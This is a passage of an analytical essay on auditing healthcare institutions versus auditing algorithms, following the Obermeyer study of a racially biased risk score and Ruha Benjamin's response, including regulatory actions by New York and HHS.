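Benjamin ends her essay by asking for tools for "evaluating the production of risk by institutions", instead of software that assesses how risky each patient is. She wants the public to be able to hold those institutions accountable for the harm they do. She doesn't describe such a tool or name anyone who has built one, but a hospital's own records contain much of the data it would need.

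### Measuring what a hospital does

To audit a score, one takes patients with the same score and compares how sick they are. To audit a hospital, one would take patients who are equally sick and compare what the hospital does for them. With H for health need and T for some form of treatment, such as a referral to a specialist, the hospital treats Black and White patients alike if

E[T | H, W] = E[T | H, B]

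The risk score does not appear in this formula, so an auditor could apply it to a hospital that uses no algorithm at all.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a version of this test when they compared spending on equally ill patients. They used the result to explain the algorithm's bias but did not name the hospital. Reporters quickly identified the company that sold the software, but readers of the study could not tell which health system had spent less on its Black patients, so the public Benjamin writes about could not hold that system accountable.

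Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston came closer to what she asked for. According to Scienceline's *Algorithms can help us combat racial bias* (2023), its administrators went through nearly a decade of data on patients with symptoms of heart failure and found that 67 percent of White patients had gone to the cardiology unit, where patients do better, but only 53 percent of Black patients had. The hospital then started a pilot program. If a doctor chooses general care over cardiology for a Black or Latino heart patient, the screen shows a message that the patient's group has had "historically inequitable access to the Cardiology service" and a suggestion to change the admission, though the doctor still decides.

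The hospital studied its own conduct and aimed the resulting software at doctors instead of patients. Benjamin made a similar point at New York University, where she recommended "cultural humility", by which she meant examining the values that practitioners bring to an encounter rather than fixating on their patients' culture. She also mentioned a map by The New Inquiry, a nonprofit group, that predicts where white-collar crime will occur, whereas most predictive policing tools target street crime.

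A difference in admission rates is not enough to show unequal treatment, because one group may be sicker than the other. Coots and colleagues give an example from lung cancer screening. In the trial data they analyze, 62 percent of White people and 74 percent of Black people have an estimated risk above 2 percent, the level at which screening is expected to do more good than harm. If doctors screened the highest-risk 62 percent of each group, they would leave out Black people with risks between 2 and about 2.6 percent, who could expect to benefit. An auditor who looked only at referral rates could push a hospital into a similar mistake.

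But an auditor can adjust for too much. Coots and colleagues cite research showing that one of the strongest predictors of admission to a cardiology service is whether the patient has already seen an outpatient cardiologist at the same hospital. It also found large racial disparities in who had done so within the past year. If the auditor compares only patients with the same history of cardiology visits, part of the racial gap in admissions will disappear. Yet the hospital may have caused that part by making it harder for Black patients to get the earlier appointment.

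Benjamin's phrase "production of risk" also suggests a more ambitious audit than one that compares treatment. An auditor would have to estimate how much illness or death a hospital causes or fails to prevent, and would need an outcome to judge it by. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that judging hospitals by death and readmission rates, two obvious candidates, penalizes those that serve poor or non-White patients. Suppose two hospitals give equally good care, but many patients of one cannot afford their medication. More of that hospital's patients will be readmitted, so it will look worse. The auditor could adjust for poverty, but then a hospital that neglects its poor patients might look better than it should. An auditor of institutions therefore still faces the problem of choosing a label, and a bad choice could take money or reputation away from the hospitals that Black patients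 depend on.

### The case for starting with the algorithm

Six weeks after the study appeared, its coauthor Mullainathan (2019) argued in the New York Times that algorithms are the easier place to begin. His article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compared the study with a hiring experiment he had published 15 years earlier with the economist Marianne Bertrand. They had answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which were randomly given distinctively Black names. Applicants with White names got 50 percent more callbacks. The work took months of scraping advertisements, faxing résumés and waiting for employers to leave voice messages, and the researchers still could not tell from the average result whether any particular firm had discriminated.

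Mullainathan writes that the health care algorithm was far simpler to audit. The audit involved checking what the software would do with a patient, hundreds of thousands of times, and mapping the differences by race. He says the algorithm was also simpler to repair, since the researchers and the manufacturer had each built a prototype without the bias, while training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. He recalls a family portrait from his childhood in which the faces were barely visible because the equipment had been calibrated for white skin. He writes that fixing such a camera is much easier than fixing a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

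The camera comparison leaves out the source of this algorithm's error. A badly calibrated camera distorts faces whatever the photographer thinks of the people being photographed. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, but its scores were misleading because of how the health system had treated patients. A closer analogy would be a camera that learned what to record from a biased photographer's work. Mullainathan's practical point still holds, since changing the label reduced the bias without anyone first reforming the health system.

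Obermeyer and colleagues write that "label biases are fixable". They argue that developers need better labels, which take knowledge of the field, work on the data and repeated trials, rather than a new statistical technique, such as one that removes the correlation between race and the other inputs. Private companies already invest heavily in labels that help them predict consumers' behavior, so the researchers see no reason why health care should not get the same effort. Coots and colleagues conclude more cautiously that label bias is fixable and preventable "at least in some circumstances". They want people to judge an algorithm by its effects on patients' lives, not by its inputs or by whether it selects equal shares of each group.

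Mullainathan does not think the market will make these repairs on its own. He wants rules requiring companies to store the data they use to build and test their algorithms, much as financial firms must keep and report records without revealing commercial secrets. A "well-funded regulatory agency with highly trained auditors" would examine this data. He says better algorithms could then help ensure equal treatment, but concedes that they "won't resolve the deep, structural bias" in American society.

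Benjamin could accept most of this. She praises the study for its contribution to socially conscious technology. According to CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers*, she later said that technologies can be improved but are not the ultimate solution to structural racism. A hospital can change an algorithm's label quickly while also working over a longer period to change how it treats people.

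Examining the institution can also help developers find errors in an algorithm. Coots and colleagues discuss an American Heart Association score that predicts whether patients hospitalized with heart failure will die there. It assigns Black patients a lower risk because fewer of the Black patients in the original data died. One possible explanation is that Black patients had more trouble getting admitted, so those who were admitted had unusually good access to care and were healthier. The score might then underestimate the danger to Black patients at a hospital with poorer patients. Checking the label might not reveal this error, because death in the hospital measures what the score is meant to predict more directly than cost measured health need. An auditor would need to know how patients came to be admitted.

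The two approaches can lead to different decisions about when the work is finished. Carol and Denise, the two patients in the earlier example, have the same four chronic conditions, but Denise has more trouble getting appointments. Suppose the hospital retrains the algorithm to predict chronic conditions, and both women now get a care manager. Someone auditing the score can report that the bias is gone, while someone auditing the hospital would find that Denise still waits longer to see her specialist, although her care manager may help with that. An agency with the power to inspect only software will close the case once the score is fixed.

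They also differ over what an auditor may question. The algorithm's designers and the researchers who retrained it both took the number of places in the program as given. An auditor of the institution could ask why the hospital pays for so few nurses. The auditor could also ask why the hospital profits from lower costs, since a better label would not change how hospitals are paid. Marshall Chin, a physician and ethicist at the University of Chicago, raised the issue of profit in Awesome Capital's *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019). He said that choosing cost may reflect "misplaced priorities" and that the industry would have to think about rewarding good outcomes for patients instead of savings.

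Mullainathan has the better case for starting with the algorithm, because it was already allocating care and its developers knew how to improve it. But that does not justify restricting his proposed regulator to algorithms, since the records used to expose the biased score also showed the spending gap.

### Who can get the records

Mullainathan's claim that the audit was easy depends on access that few researchers have. The team worked from the records of one hospital that used the software, not from the national data on which the company had trained it. Benjamin writes that the team "gained access to the training data, algorithm, and contextual data", which could wrongly suggest that the company had shared its files.

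They contacted the company only afterwards, took no money from it and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report. A hospital that buys a risk score may therefore be able to get it audited without the vendor's help. An audit of the hospital is harder to arrange from outside, because the hospital controls the records. It can volunteer, as Brigham and Women's did, but Benjamin wants the public to be able to hold institutions accountable, which would probably require a regulator with the power to demand the data.

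Users can sometimes spot trouble with much simpler methods. Christine Vogeli, who co-wrote the study, was director of evaluation and research for population health at Partners HealthCare, a hospital system in Boston. A few years before the study appeared, her team tested Optum's algorithm, mapped the patients with high scores, and found many of them in affluent areas. In an article reposted by Awesome Capital, Vogeli said this left the team "uncomfortable with just using the tool". The map gave them enough reason for caution, although it could not show that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

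Partners kept the tool, but its staff also considered whether patients had several chronic conditions, often went to the emergency department or had missed appointments. Primary care doctors decided whom to offer a place in its program. Partners treated a missed appointment as a possible reason to offer more help, whereas hospital staff might take it as a sign of a "noncompliant" patient, the label Benjamin criticizes. According to Vogeli, only about 15 percent of candidates for the program, which served about 14,000 patients at a time, qualified on the score alone. In 2019 Partners replaced Optum's algorithm with a tool that uses only information about chronic conditions.

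### How later writers have used the essay

Writers who cite both Benjamin's essay and the study by Obermeyer and colleagues tend to take the measurements from the study and the argument about institutions from the essay. In *Racism In, Racism Out*, LaRock and Batorsky (2021) cite Benjamin for the view that the algorithm's bias continues a long history of mistreatment. They call the belief that the right technical adjustments will make an algorithm fair "careful construction", and argue that this approach doesn't address the structural causes. They still want audits, but only if they are "truly independent, mandatory, and binding". They also want hospitals and governments to consider not using an algorithm at all, an option that auditors miss when they ask only how to improve one.

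LaRock and Batorsky wrongly describe the study as the product of an unpaid collaboration with Optum. The collaboration came after the study. Their worry does apply to the repair of the algorithm, because Optum could decide how long to cooperate and whether to release a corrected version. They also suggest that an audit before the software was used could have prevented harm, since the claims data already existed. That is plausible because claims include diagnoses, but the auditor would have had to compare the scores with patients' illness instead of their costs.

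Nursing homes offer the clearest illustration of Benjamin's closing demand. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* (Berridge and Grigorovich, 2022) cites her essay on the limits of correcting bias in single algorithms while institutions go on producing inequality. The article describes growing interest in software that would predict which residents with dementia will become aggressive. Such software treats aggression as a symptom of the resident's disease and does not address overcrowding, boredom or a shortage of staff, which can also provoke it. A nursing home could have a perfectly unbiased prediction for each resident and still be causing the aggression it predicts. An audit of the institution could start with staffing and crowding, which are easy to count.

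Boenig-Liptsin (2025), in *Precision justice*, quotes the closing demand in full and reads the essay as a critique of optimization, the search for the best value of some chosen quantity. On this reading, Benjamin exposes a contradiction in the health system, which should maximize health but uses a model that turns that aim into a cost to minimize.

The essay supports this only in part. Benjamin never uses the word "optimization". She mentions the pressure on hospitals to minimize spending, and she observes that results will differ depending on whether the goal is to lower costs or to increase access to care. But she presents that observation as part of what Obermeyer and colleagues had already drawn from earlier research on how data scientists define their problems. Boenig-Liptsin also conflates minimizing costs, which the hospital wanted, with minimizing error in predicting them, which the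 algorithm was built to do. A high prediction got a patient more care. The article's argument that Benjamin wants to rethink risk itself is better supported, since her last sentence moves the source of risk from the patient to the institution.

Boenig-Liptsin's main example shows how optimizing within a limit can hide the choice to accept that limit. When the pandemic stopped British students from sitting their university entrance exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to calculate their grades. The algorithm adjusted teachers' assessments, partly to keep admissions within the number of university places, and the government did not seriously consider adding places. After protests, it gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. A hospital that ranks patients for a fixed number of nurses also accepts a shortage, even if its ranking is fair.

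### What regulators, Optum and the researchers did

The heads of New York's financial services and health departments responded at once, writing on 25 October 2019 to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reported that they told the company to show that the algorithm, part of a product called Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory, or stop using it. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reported that the letter began an investigation and relied on a state ban on insurers' use of discriminatory algorithms.

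The regulators agreed with Benjamin about intent. They also wrote that relying on such algorithms appeared to make racial discrimination the policy of insurers and health providers. But their demand concerned the software, so UnitedHealth could have met it by withdrawing or correcting Impact Pro, without any hospital examining why it spent less on Black patients.

Optum had by then worked with the researchers on the trial version that reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include such improvements in a future round of development, but as of early November the company had not commented on whether it would add them to the product. Mullainathan reported in December that his team had offered health systems free help building an unbiased replacement and had "many takers".

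In 2021 Obermeyer, Mullainathan and others turned their method into a guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. It tells organizations to list the algorithms they use, compare what each one predicts with what it ought to predict, and retrain or abandon those that fail. It also recommends a permanent process for catching new cases of bias. This makes the institution responsible for its software, but the audit still tests the algorithm.

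In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services took a similar approach in a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. As issued, the rule prohibited hospitals and other recipients of federal health funds from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. It also required them to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Optum's algorithm excluded race, so a hospital looking for tools with race as an input would have missed it, although the general prohibition could still have applied.

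New York's regulators later moved closer to Benjamin's proposal by asking about patients' health and not only about a piece of software. On 30 November 2022 the state's financial services department sent health insurers a letter with a mandatory questionnaire about the steps they were taking to measure differences in health outcomes between demographic groups, according to HSF Kramer's *NY DFS issues industry letter on health outcomes and disparities* (2022). But the department asked insurers to describe their own efforts, whereas an auditor would have measured the outcomes independently.
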